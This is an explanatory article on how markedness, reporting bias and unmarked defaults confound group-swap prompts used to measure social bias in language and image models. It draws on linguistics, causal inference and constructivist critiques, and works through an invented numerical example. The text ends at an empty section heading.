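# Markedness and unmarked defaults as confounds in demographic-swap prompts for generative models

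## Group-swap prompts and the groups that go unnamed

Group-swap prompts are two or more prompts to a generative model that are identical except for a group term, a word or phrase that says which demographic group someone belongs to. Researchers use them to look for social bias in models that generate text or images. They might ask a language model for a short story about "a Black doctor", ask again for one about "a White doctor", and compare the two. Or they might ask the model to label the tone of the sentence "The Black doctor explained the results to the family" as positive, neutral or negative, then repeat the request with "White" in place of "Black". If the answers differ, researchers usually attribute the difference to the doctor's race.

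The method is also called counterfactual bias evaluation. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, say it aims to measure whether a task's outcome stays the same across groups, all else being equal. Testers usually work from templates, which are sentences with a slot for the group term. Kohankhaki and colleagues built one set from Wikipedia descriptions of occupations, such as the statement that a cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics. They put a slot before the job title and filled it with different race words in turn. A job definition has no sentiment, so any label except "neutral" is a mistake, and the tester can count the mistakes for each group.

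Group-swap tests rely on "all else being equal". The tester changes a word to learn about a group, so that word must do nothing except indicate which group the doctor belongs to. American writers often mention that a doctor is Black and seldom mention that a doctor is White. When a model is trained on their writing, "a Black doctor" and "a White doctor" therefore appear in its training text at different rates and in different contexts, even though the phrases have the same length and grammar. Kohankhaki and colleagues point out that the method does not account for this difference.

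It helps to have names for the versions of the prompt:

| Version | Example | Does the prompt contain a race word? | Do American writers usually name this group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified prompt | "a doctor" | No | No group to name |
| Explicit minority prompt | "a Black doctor" | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit majority prompt | "a White doctor" | Yes | No |

"Majority" here means the group that usually goes unnamed, whatever its size. Women are about half of the population, but "a female doctor" still belongs in the same row as "a Black doctor". Many tests use only the two versions that name a group. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding the version that names none, so that testers can compare "a CEO" with "a White CEO" and see the effect of including the word "White".

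The wording can produce a spurious gap, a measured difference between the Black doctor and the White doctor that is not a response to the group itself. It can also produce a hidden gap, where the model treats the two doctors differently but the wording cancels, reverses or masks the difference. Telling these cases apart requires separating the group effect (the change due to the group the doctor is understood to belong to) from the marking effect (the change due to naming a group at all, or naming one that usually goes unnamed).

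### Marked and unmarked

Markedness is the asymmetry by which speakers name one member of a contrast explicitly ("female doctor") and leave the other to be understood ("doctor"). In *Taken for Granted*, the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel traces the idea to a 1930 letter in which the linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy pointed out to his colleague Roman Jakobson that in certain pairs of speech sounds, one sound has a feature that the other lacks. The sound with the feature is marked. Haspelmath (2006) explains in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* that Trubetzkoy's main way of identifying the marked sound was to find a position where the contrast disappears and see which sound still occurs there. That sound is the unmarked one. In German, for example, of *d* and *t*, only *t* can stand at the end of a syllable, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same, which makes *t*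 unmarked and *d* marked.

Jakobson soon applied the distinction to meanings. The Russian word *oslíca* means only a female donkey, while *osël* can mean a male donkey or donkeys in general. So the unmarked word does not simply mean the opposite of the marked one, and often does not specify whether the marked feature, here female sex, is present.

The unmarked member of a pair has two readings, which Bybee (2010) sets out in *Markedness*. On the general reading, the contrast between the two words doesn't matter, while on the specific reading, the unmarked word means the opposite of its marked partner. Bybee's example is that a poet can be male or female, while a poetess must be female. In *Marked and unmarked* (1982), Linda Waugh calls these readings the "zero-interpretation" and the "minus-interpretation".

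"A doctor" also has both a general and a specific reading. In "see a doctor if the fever lasts", the doctor's race is irrelevant. In "a doctor came in, followed by a Black doctor", most readers will infer that the first doctor was not Black, and many will picture a White one. A tester who compares "a doctor" with "a Black doctor" therefore can't tell from the wording which comparison they have made. If the model's output reflects the general reading, the test compares a doctor of unspecified race with a Black doctor. If it reflects the specific reading, the test compares a White doctor with a Black one, and only the Black doctor's race is stated.

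Markedness theory fits race less well than it fits categories with two members. Trubetzkoy had pairs in mind, and Bybee notes that the analysis becomes artificial for larger categories. The second person ("you"), for example, is not just the absence of the first and third. Similarly, "not Black" leaves several groups open. Readers or models tend to take it to mean White because White is the unmarked default, the group they assume when a text names none.

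Kohankhaki and colleagues credit Waugh's article with extending markedness to social categories, as do Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky in *Marked Personas* (2023). Cheng and colleagues attribute an earlier extension beyond grammar to the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss in 1963. Waugh closed with examples from other systems of signs, including blackness and whiteness, and homosexuality and heterosexuality. She also noted that texts in the United States tend to state when a person is female but leave it implied when a person is male.

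Jakobson, though, had a social example from the start. Wurzel, in *On Markedness*, quotes a 1930 letter in which Jakobson told Trubetzkoy that the Chekists, the early Soviet secret police, took everyone for a member of the White Guard unless there was proof to the contrary in the particular case. Soviet allegiance was therefore the marked element. The example shows that a default is a presumption that holds until somebody overturns it, regardless of how many people actually belong to each group.

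Sociologists took up the idea to describe attention. In *Sociology of the unmarked*, Brekhus (1998) argued that sociologists spent most of their effort on the marked, although the unmarked makes up most of social life. Zerubavel recounts that when Brekhus said he was studying gay people in the suburbs, listeners often asked whether he was gay, but nobody asked whether he was suburban. One remedy Brekhus proposed was to mark everything, giving every point on a social continuum the same explicit treatment. An explicit majority prompt, such as "a White doctor", does this. It is a good way to make people notice whiteness, but it has a drawback for measurement because it gives the model a phrase that ordinary writers rarely use.

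Zerubavel looked for the asymmetry in word counts. A Google search for "openly gay" gave him 3,740,000 hits and one for "openly straight" only 32,800, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, though straight people far outnumber gay people. Hit counts are a rough measure, and the word "openly" biases this comparison because it suggests something a person might have had to hide. Zerubavel cites the history of the closet here. "Working mom" has less of this problem, and it still outnumbered "working dad" by about seventy to one.

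### Formal marking and social marking

Formal and social marking usually occur together in these examples, but a group-swap test can separate them. Formal marking is an added piece of language, such as the suffix in "poetess" or the word "Black" before "doctor". Social marking occurs when members of a community find one group worth mentioning and another not. "A Black doctor" has both kinds of marking, while "a White doctor" has only formal marking, because American writers usually leave that group unnamed.

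The socially marked group can also get the shorter phrase, when English has a separate noun for it. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) insert terms for race, queerness and disability into English sentences about "a person", "a woman" or "a man". They add a word for straight women ("I was talking to a straight woman") but replace the noun for lesbians ("I was talking to a lesbian"). Zerubavel argues more generally that a language tends to have more labels for what its speakers find remarkable than for what they take for granted.

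Haspelmath would rather linguists dropped the word "markedness". He counts twelve senses of it, connected only by family resemblance, and argues that plainer terms are better, such as "overtly coded" for a meaning that gets its own word or affix and "rare" for something seldom found. At least three of his senses are relevant to the phrase "White doctor". The phrase is overtly coded and, if the account above is right, uncommon in texts. But White doctors are common in the United States, so the phrase is unmarked in the sense of rarity in the world. Haspelmath adds that only frequency in texts matters for explaining language, and that it often doesn't match frequency in the world. Bybee partly agrees with him. She finds that "marked" has come to mean little more than "unusual", but insists that the patterns behind it are real and need explaining.

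The objection matters for testing models because "markedness" is a fair name for a pattern in how people write, but it does not yet explain what a model did with a particular prompt. If a tester attributes an odd result for "a White doctor" to markedness, the cause may be the extra word, the rarity of the phrase, or a suggestion that race matters to what follows. A tester would check each of these with a different control.

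### Why text misstates the world

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to state what is unusual and omit what is expected, so text frequencies misrepresent how common things are. In the standard example, which Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez relate from earlier work, "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana", even though most people would agree that bananas are typically yellow. Writers can leave out "yellow" because readers already assume it.

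This reflects the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. The linguist Stephen Levinson built on it, proposing that expressions have default interpretations. A plain description suggests the typical case, so a speaker who means something else has to say so, which Levinson summarized as "marked messages indicate marked situations".

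Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez apply this to people using two captions from a collection of photographs, "a little girl in a pink dress" and "an Asian girl in a pink dress". They read the difference as a sign that the annotator took white to be the default for little girls. Two captions prove little, but they illustrate the pattern well. Under that default, "a white girl" is a marked message about an unmarked situation, the combination that Levinson's principle gives a reader least reason to expect. The same is true of "a White doctor", and a person who reads that phrase may well wonder why the writer mentioned race.

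Suppose that a collection of articles mentions 800 White doctors and 50 Black doctors, and that the writers state race for one in a hundred of the White doctors and one in five of the Black doctors. The collection will then contain "White doctor" 8 times and "Black doctor" 10 times. Anyone who learned from these labelled cases alone would think that most doctors were Black, though White doctors outnumber Black doctors by sixteen to one. The other 832 mentions will say only "a doctor", and 792 of those doctors, about 95%, will be White.

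Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez observe that unmarked messages tend to outnumber marked ones for any attribute, because including every detail in a description would be inefficient. Texts therefore refer to many Black doctors simply as "doctors". Kohankhaki and colleagues apply this to testing and conclude that text without a group term probably represents a mix of people, not just the unmarked group.

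### Defaults depend on the setting

Whether a group is marked depends on context. The gender default reverses between "doctor" and "nurse", since people say "male nurse" but "female nurse" sounds redundant, as Zerubavel notes. A tester who always treats the male version as the explicit majority prompt will therefore mislabel the nurse prompts. Defaults also vary by place. Israeli news organizations have correspondents for "Arab Affairs" but none for "Jewish Affairs", which Zerubavel takes as evidence that Jewishness is considered ordinary there and Arabness is not. The prompt itself can also shift the default, since few readers will picture a White doctor in a story set in a Nigerian village clinic.

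In German, *Arzt* means both a male doctor and a doctor in general, while *Ärztin* means a female doctor. A tester who translates the English prompts "a doctor" and "a female doctor" into German therefore gets a different contrast, because the German word closest to the unspecified "doctor" is also the word for a male one.

In their study of English-language models, Cheng and colleagues treat White as the unmarked race and man as the unmarked gender. They base this choice on earlier measurements of web text and of models trained on it, and they warn that the status of a social category depends on context. In principle, any socially powerful group can be the default. Kohankhaki and colleagues, who propose testing "a CEO" beside "a White CEO", acknowledge that the tester must know which groups are unmarked for the model, which requires detailed knowledge of its training text. If the developer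 keeps that text private, the tester has to infer the default from the model's behaviour.

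## Why changing one group word changes several things at once

Replacing "White" with "Black" in a prompt about a doctor changes one word, but the two words differ in the group they name, how often writers use them, their connotations (the tone and associations a word carries beyond the group it refers to), and what they suggest about why the writer mentioned race. If a model is rating the doctor, any of these differences could change the rating, and the tester sees only their combined effect.

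Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment. In statistics, a treatment is whatever an experimenter changes, and this one combines a change in the doctor's race with the language needed to express it. Yang and colleagues note that the edit itself is definite, since anyone can list the words that changed. It is uncertain how those words change the way the model interprets the prompt.

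### Versions of a treatment

The idea comes from medical statistics. Researchers who compare treatments usually assume that each patient has one outcome with surgery and one without it. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) consider an operation performed by several surgeons who differ in skill. The same patient then has several possible outcomes with surgery, so the effect of surgery on that patient has no single value until somebody specifies the surgeon.

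They write *Y*(*a*, *k*) for a patient's outcome under treatment *a* in version *k*. Treatment variation irrelevance is the condition that the version makes no difference, for any patient or any treatment:

*Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k′*) for every pair of versions *k* and *k′* of treatment *a*.

In a group-swap test, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the doctor's race to the treatment, and the wordings to the versions of the treatment. A tester can convey that a doctor is Black with "a Black doctor", "an African American doctor" or "a doctor, who is Black". For a White doctor, the tester can write "a White doctor", "a Caucasian doctor" or, as is most common in American writing, just "a doctor". Treatment variation irrelevance holds if every wording for a group gives the same score. Testers can check this more easily than doctors can, because a model can process the same prompt in dozens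 of wordings, but a patient can't have the same operation with three different surgeons.

Random variation in a model's answers doesn't break the condition. An appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (VanderWeele, 2018) requires only that each individual have a unique outcome or a unique distribution of outcomes. The condition fails when the distribution changes with the wording. VanderWeele and Hernan also point out that a version can matter for one outcome but not for another. "Caucasian" and "White" might produce the same diagnosis but stories with a different tone, so a tester who has checked the wordings on one task has to check them again on the next.

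If the versions do matter, a researcher can either treat each one as a separate treatment, reporting the effect of surgery by a particular surgeon, or average over surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan defend the average for policy questions, since a health service choosing between surgery and radiation can't send every patient to its best surgeon.

Averaging over wordings is harder to justify, because the tester has to choose the weights. The "White" average will consist almost entirely of prompts that say only "a doctor" if the weights follow American usage, but of phrases American writers seldom use if every explicit term gets equal weight. The two methods can give different results, even for which group scores higher.

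Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, describe a related assumption with two parts: the treatment has no hidden versions, and the outcome that arises naturally equals the outcome an intervention produces. A prompt that explicitly names the majority group puts the second part in doubt. In ordinary use, most White doctors appear in a model's input simply as "doctors", and the model may respond differently to them than to "a White doctor" in a tester's template.

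Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, not an assumption. He adds that it needs no change even if versions of a treatment have side effects on the outcome. This dispute makes little difference to testing models. If the phrase "White doctor" has side effects on the score, a tester who leaves them out will get the wrong group effect whether consistency is a theorem or an assumption.

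Yang and colleagues adapt three remedies to prompts. A tester can refine the edit until the differences between its versions no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over wordings can still be interpreted. They choose a form of averaging and compare each group swap with a paraphrase baseline, which is the change in output produced by a harmless rewording of similar size. In their experiments, many apparent demographic effects were no larger than this baseline. The baseline shows how sensitive the model is to edits in general, but it doesn't remove the specific effect of an odd phrase, because a good paraphrase usually isn't odd. Yang and colleagues say that their tests measure an average effect of the wordings used, not of the underlying attribute.

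### Information equivalence

Even if every wording for a group gave the same score, the group word could still change what a reader believes about the rest of the scene. Political scientists met this problem in surveys that describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set it out with four quantities. *Z* is the version of the text, *D* is the belief that the researcher wants to change, *B* stands for the reader's beliefs about background features of the scenario, and *Y* is the response. The two texts are information equivalent if they leave the background beliefs of every respondent the same:

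*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0).

If the two texts give readers different pictures of the background, *B*, the text can affect the response through *B* as well as through *D*, and the measured effect need not have any relation to the effect of *D*. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two sets of readers alike on average but can't make two different texts imply the same background.

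Dafoe and colleagues expect most texts to fail the condition. They assume that readers know roughly how attributes are correlated in the real world and update their beliefs by conditional probability. A reader who learns that a country is a democracy should therefore think it more likely to be rich and European. In 2015 they tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was either a democracy or not. They also asked the respondents about ten background attributes of the country, including its region, religion and oil reserves. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat these attributes as consequences of democracy.

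In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups of readers gave different answers on all ten attributes, each time in the predicted direction. These were placebo tests, which check for an effect on something the treatment should not change. Few researchers had thought to run them. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based experiments and found any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

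Asking respondents to think of the situation in the abstract made no real difference. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the imbalance on those details and closely related ones, but not on religion or oil. In the most effective scenario, luck decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the elected government stayed in power. Because the outcome depended on the path of a bullet, respondents had little reason to revise their beliefs about the country's religion.

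This design is hard to apply to race. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study that asked Americans about welfare for an applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced the differences in what respondents assumed about her work history and criminal record. But their answers still differed by name on whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. A story about chance could not remove those differences, since it is hard to imagine an event that randomly assigns an adult's race without changing the rest of her life.

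A tester can run placebo tests on a model by asking where the doctor works, how old she is, or what kind of patients she sees, and checking whether the answers change with the group term. However, the model's answers about the scene may not match whatever determines its rating. Adding details to the prompt also has a limit, which Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint. Each extra detail makes it more likely that readers will find the combination hard to believe.

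### What a mention implies

Suppose a hospital manager writes to the staff, "Our new doctor, who is left-handed, starts on Monday." Most readers will wonder why handedness matters, and some will guess that the hospital has to order different instruments. The manager didn't say this. Readers infer it by assuming that the manager is following Grice's maxim of quantity, so the detail must have a use.

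Unusual wording also leads readers to infer that the situation is unusual. In 1984 the linguist Laurence Horn described a "division of pragmatic labour", in which speakers use ordinary expressions for ordinary situations and longer or odder expressions for unusual ones. For example, "He killed the sheriff" suggests a shooting, while "He caused the sheriff to die" suggests something roundabout, such as tampering with the sheriff's gun, even though both sentences could describe either event. Levinson's principle about marked messages covers the same cases.

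"A White doctor" can prompt two inferences. A reader may conclude that race matters to what follows because the writer mentions it. The phrase is also unusual, so the reader may look for something unusual in the setting, such as a clinic where most of the doctors are not White, or a complaint about discrimination. "A Black doctor" probably has a weaker effect in American text, where readers can attribute the mention of race to habit. A rater who expects a complaint about discrimination may well give a lower score, even though neither inference is about what White doctors are like.

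A language model will do something similar only if several conditions hold. The training text has to contain the pattern, so that passages with the phrase "White doctor" differ in subject or tone from passages about doctors who happen to be White. Rarity alone is not enough, since "a doctor named Ambrose" is also rare but doesn't help predict the next paragraph. The model has to learn the pattern from fairly few examples. The pattern then has to carry over from novels and news articles to a one-line template, and persist through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also has to affect what the tester measures. A model might continue a story about "a White doctor" with a racial dispute and still give the doctor the same rating as anyone else.

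Kohankhaki and colleagues found that models labelled texts naming White people as negative unusually often, and they conjecture that markedness in the training text is the cause. Their scores are consistent with this but don't show which of these conditions held.

None of the conditions requires the model to represent a writer's purpose. Learned associations between "White doctor" and the words that tend to surround it could produce the same output. A tester could try to separate the two explanations by giving a reason for mentioning race, such as by opening the prompt with "The registry records the race of every doctor." A person who had inferred from the mention that race was important would then have less reason to think so. If the model's score for "a White doctor" stayed just as low, association would be the better explanation.

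### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model rates doctors from 0 to 1, and "a doctor" scores 0.70. Naming any attribute lowers the score by 0.03. The group effect for Black doctors, relative to White ones, is −0.05. The phrase "White doctor" lowers the score by a further 0.07 because it is unusual. Assume for now that the model always treats an unspecified doctor as White.

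| Prompt | Start | Naming an attribute | Group effect | Unusual phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "a Black doctor" | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.62 |
| "a White doctor" | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.60 |

A tester who compares the Black doctor with the unspecified one gets 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08. The difference has the right sign but overstates the group effect by more than half, because it includes the drop caused by naming an attribute.

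Comparing the two explicit prompts cancels the penalty for naming a race, since both name one, but not the penalty for the unusual phrase. That remaining penalty is large enough to reverse the sign of the gap, so the model appears to favour Black doctors slightly (0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02) although it lowers their score by 0.05.

The tester now adds a control adjective unrelated to race. "A tall doctor" scores 0.67, which is 0.03 lower than "a doctor". This drop measures the effect of naming an attribute, assuming that height doesn't affect the rating and that "tall" doesn't change other beliefs about the doctor. The second assumption is shaky because tall people are more often men, so a careful tester would use several adjectives. If both assumptions hold, the group effect is 0.62 − 0.67 = −0.05.

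"A White doctor" scores 0.07 less than "a tall doctor". In the example, all of that difference comes from the unusual phrase. A tester who has only the four scores can't know this, because the model might instead be biased against White people. If the phrase accounts for all 0.07, Black doctors have a disadvantage of 0.05 relative to White doctors. If bias accounts for all of it, they have an advantage of 0.02. If the phrase accounts for 0.02 and bias for 0.05, the model treats the groups alike.

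If the model takes "a tall doctor" to be White, as the example assumes, then any disfavour of White people has already lowered that prompt's score too, and the remaining 0.07 must come from the wording. But the scores don't show that the model does this. It may respond to "a tall doctor" without assigning any race, in which case disfavour of White people would appear only when the prompt names them.

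A closer control would use an adjective that is as rare before "doctor" as "White" is, perhaps "left-handed", but "left-handed" wouldn't suggest that race is at issue. To match the social meaning too, the tester would need another group that usually goes unnamed, as in "a straight doctor", and the model may respond to straight people as a group as well as to the unusual wording.

### When "a doctor" is a mixture

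The assumption that a doctor of unspecified race is always White is also too simple. Dafoe and colleagues note that respondents' beliefs about an attribute will probably still vary when a scenario gives no direct information about it. Suppose the model takes "a doctor" to be Black 20% of the time. When the prompt doesn't mention race, a doctor the model takes to be Black scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so "a doctor" averages 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.69. If the model also takes "a tall doctor" to be Black 20% of the time, the average for that prompt drops from 0.67 to 0.66.

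| "A Black doctor" compared with | Unspecified doctor always White | Unspecified doctor Black 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| "a tall doctor" | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| "a White doctor" | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Comparing against the control adjective was accurate before, but it now understates the effect by a fifth because some of the doctors in the comparison group are also Black. In general, if the model treats a doctor of unspecified race as Black in a share *q* of cases, the comparison with "a tall doctor" gives −0.05 × (1 − *q*), and the comparison with "a doctor" gives that amount minus the naming penalty of 0.03.

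At *q* = 0.6, the comparison with "a doctor" gives exactly −0.05, which is correct only because naming widens the gap by 0.03 and the mixture narrows it by 0.03. At *q* = 1, which might be close to the truth for a story set in a Nigerian village, the same comparison gives −0.03, all of it from naming. The comparison with "a tall doctor" gives zero, even though the model still rates Black doctors lower than White ones.

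A tester who knew *q* could correct for it by dividing −0.04 by 0.8. When a model writes a story or draws a picture, testers can sometimes see which race it gave the doctor and estimate the share by counting. With a rating alone, they have nothing to count, and a share estimated from stories may not apply to ratings.

The arithmetic also assumes that the effects are additive. In a real model they may interact. For instance, a model trained to avoid racial bias might give a more middling score whenever a prompt mentions race, which would shrink the group effect in the prompts that state the group.

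### The constructivist objection

Many philosophers and legal scholars reject the worked example's assumption that the group effect is separate from the wording and that better controls would reveal it. On a constructivist view, race is a social status that does not exist apart from the practices, inequalities and meanings that make it up, so an experiment cannot hold all of those fixed and change only race. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, relates this objection to machine learning, where some methods for measuring fairness assume that race can change while a person's other attributes stay the same.

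In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. To find discrimination, she says, researchers need an account of the social meanings that constitute the groups and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings. She argues that a difference in outcomes between otherwise identical people cannot replace either.

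Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recounts her example of a society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who measured the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the point, because people make way for Royals and the cape only shows who is a Royal.

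Weinberger also describes how the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compared race to a "bundle of sticks" in 2016. On their view, race has many elements, and an experiment can vary some of them without varying the rest. They argue that this makes experiments on race possible, as long as researchers say which element they changed. Kohler-Hausmann draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar view of what race is.

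Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) give the most detailed version of the argument in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They consider a prosecutor who reads the files of a Black arrestee and a White arrestee, neither of whom has prior arrests. A researcher would call the files matched, but a prosecutor who knows that American police arrest Black people more often will find the Black arrestee's clean record unexpected and the White arrestee's ordinary. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the White arrestee is the unexpected one.

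Equalizing the files in one respect therefore makes them differ in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that choosing which facts to equalize is a moral decision about which expectations a prosecutor may act on. They also reject the usual description of race as "interacting" with the record, because the prosecutor always reads the record as belonging to someone. They compare this to reading the word "effect", which does not involve the letter "e" interacting with "ffect".

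They describe something close to markedness, and it bears on the worked example. Surprise at meeting a Black doctor, and the habit of mentioning her race, are arguably part of being a Black doctor in the United States, just as going unremarked is part of being a White one. If so, a tester who subtracts the marking effect and the connotations has removed part of what is being studied, and −0.05 is no closer to the truth than −0.08.

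Weinberger replies that experimenters usually change a signal of race rather than race itself. In a study of hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with typically Black or typically White names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents didn't perceive them that way. If employers call back fewer applicants with Black names, that shows race affected their decisions, whatever race ultimately is. Similarly, a commoner in a borrowed cape can find out whether people make way for Royals, but not why the society has Royals.

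The signal also does not have to be part of race itself. Weinberger draws a comparison with paintings. The value of a painting's authenticity depends on social convention, but a researcher can still test how authenticity affects price by listing a genuine painting as a forgery.

He also requires the experimenter to set the signal to the value it would have outside the experiment if the person belonged to the other group. This is a problem for group-swap prompts because ordinary American prose usually doesn't mention a White doctor's race. Changing "a Black doctor" to "a White doctor" therefore adds a signal that writers seldom include. Leaving race out may not solve the problem, because the model may take an unspecified doctor to be Black. The résumé study avoids this difficulty because every applicant has a name.

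Much of the dispute goes away once the tester says what the test is for. In the invented example, with an unspecified doctor always taken to be White, four reasonable questions have four different answers:

| Question | Black score minus comparison score |
|---|---|
| How does a description that mentions a doctor is Black do against one that omits race? | −0.08 |
| How do Black and White doctors compare when every prompt states race? | +0.02 |
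| How do they compare when race appears as often as writers usually mention it? | −0.015 |
| How much does the model's rating depend on the doctor's race, apart from the wording? | −0.05 |

The third answer weights the wordings by how often the articles in the earlier example mention a doctor's race, which is one in five times for Black doctors and one in a hundred for White doctors. The Black average is then 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.684, and the White average is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.699. VanderWeele and Hernan recommend this kind of average for policy, though their example averages over surgeons rather than wordings. The gap is small because most Black doctors appear in the text as "a doctor", which the model treats as White.

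A constructivist can accept −0.08 as a measure of how much mentioning race disadvantages a Black doctor, and can add that White doctors seldom have their race mentioned. A hospital whose records state everyone's race has more reason to care about the comparison between explicit prompts. It should run the test on its own forms, because a form gives a reason for mentioning race and may reduce the penalty for the unusual phrase. The result would show only how the model handles those forms, so it would not establish that the model favours Black doctors in general.

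At least some of the marking effect must be separate from race. In the example, adding "tall" also brings a 0.03 penalty, so that penalty does not depend on the meaning of "Black", even if it affects Black doctors more often than White ones.

The objection is stronger for connotation. Suppose the model gives a Black doctor a lower rating because it associates her with a poorly funded hospital. Dafoe and colleagues would count this association as a background belief that the test should hold fixed, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would count it as part of perceiving her race. Statistics can't decide between these views. Yang and colleagues say their method measures only how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate, which it sometimes is. The tester could remove the association by naming the same well-funded hospital in both prompts. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's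 account, this would also make one doctor less expected there than the other, so the tester still has to decide which of the two differences matters for the decision the model will make.

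## Whom texts and models assume when no group is named

A comparison with "a doctor" measures different things depending on whom the model assumes when the prompt doesn't mention race or gender. Researchers have studied these assumptions by comparing how writers use words, ranking captions for photographs, testing inferences, and counting the people models write about or draw. They find defaults almost everywhere, but the default person varies.

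### Web text and news

Counting pronouns is the simplest way to look for a male default in text, but the result is ambiguous. "He" outnumbers "she" in news and books, perhaps partly because of the old convention of writing "he" for a person of unknown gender. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) therefore compared contexts using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize the contexts in which a word appears. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, and it approaches 1 for words used in the same contexts. "Scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 with "researcher" but only 0.036 with "instead".

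Bailey and colleagues studied word embeddings trained on a 2017 crawl of the web containing more than 630 billion words, mostly in English. They compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.465 standard deviations. That is a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions, and well below the 1.24 that earlier work reported for the association of science with men and the arts with women. The results were similar without "man" and "he", which writers sometimes use for anybody.

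If "person" is close to "man", words for men should appear in much the same contexts as words for any human trait, while words for women should be closest to stereotypically feminine traits. Bailey and colleagues found this asymmetry in two lists of trait words. Words for men were about as close to feminine traits such as "compassionate" as to masculine traits such as "brave". Words for women were closer to the feminine traits, although that difference, taken alone, only just reached statistical significance in each list (p = 0.039 and p = 0.049). An embedding averages over every use of a word, so these results describe a tendency of web text as a whole, not the share of readers or models that would default to a man when given a particular sentence.

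For race, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted how often a race word comes directly before "person", "woman" or "man" in a 20-billion-word collection of English-language news from the web. Their rates, converted to occurrences per 10,000 uses of each noun, are as follows:

| Race word | before "person" | before "woman" | before "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38 | 160 | 130 |
| White | 19 | 48 | 53 |
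| Asian | 1.7 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Hispanic | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Native American | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

"White" comes second in every column, which might surprise a tester who expected news writers to leave whiteness out. This is partly because there are more White people to write about. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about five to one, so if the news covered women in proportion to the population, writers would call a Black woman "Black" about sixteen times as often as they call a White woman "White". On the same assumption, they would mention an Asian woman's race nearly three times as often as a White woman's. These figures are rough because some of the sources are not American and news coverage isn't proportional to the population.

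"Hispanic" does not fit the pattern. Even after the same adjustment, writers used "White" before "woman" about six times as often as "Hispanic". The gap probably reflects vocabulary more than defaults, because English also has "Latina" and "Latino", which the count left out. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez deliberately used one term per group to keep the comparison simple.

The table qualifies the earlier description of "a White doctor" as a phrase that writers rarely use. The phrase may well be rare relative to the number of White doctors, but if doctors follow the table's pattern for men and women in general, it is more common than "an Asian doctor". A tester therefore can't assume that the explicit majority prompt is the least familiar one in the set.

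Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez then looked for the same habits in language models. They measured how adding a group term to their 28,500 template sentences changed perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence's words lower probability. They tested race words on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older models that fill in missing words. Every race word tended to raise perplexity, but "black" and "white" raised it less, on average, than the others. On this measure too, "white", the term for the usual default group, is among the most expected race words.

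Gender made a more consistent difference. Race words raised perplexity less in sentences about women than in sentences about men, especially for "Asian". Terms for sexuality and gender identity showed a similar tendency in three models that predict the next word (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B). Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest as one explanation that being a woman is already a marked attribute, and that one marked attribute makes the mention of another more likely. If so, a race default measured on sentences about men may overstate the default in sentences about women.

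### Captions for photographs

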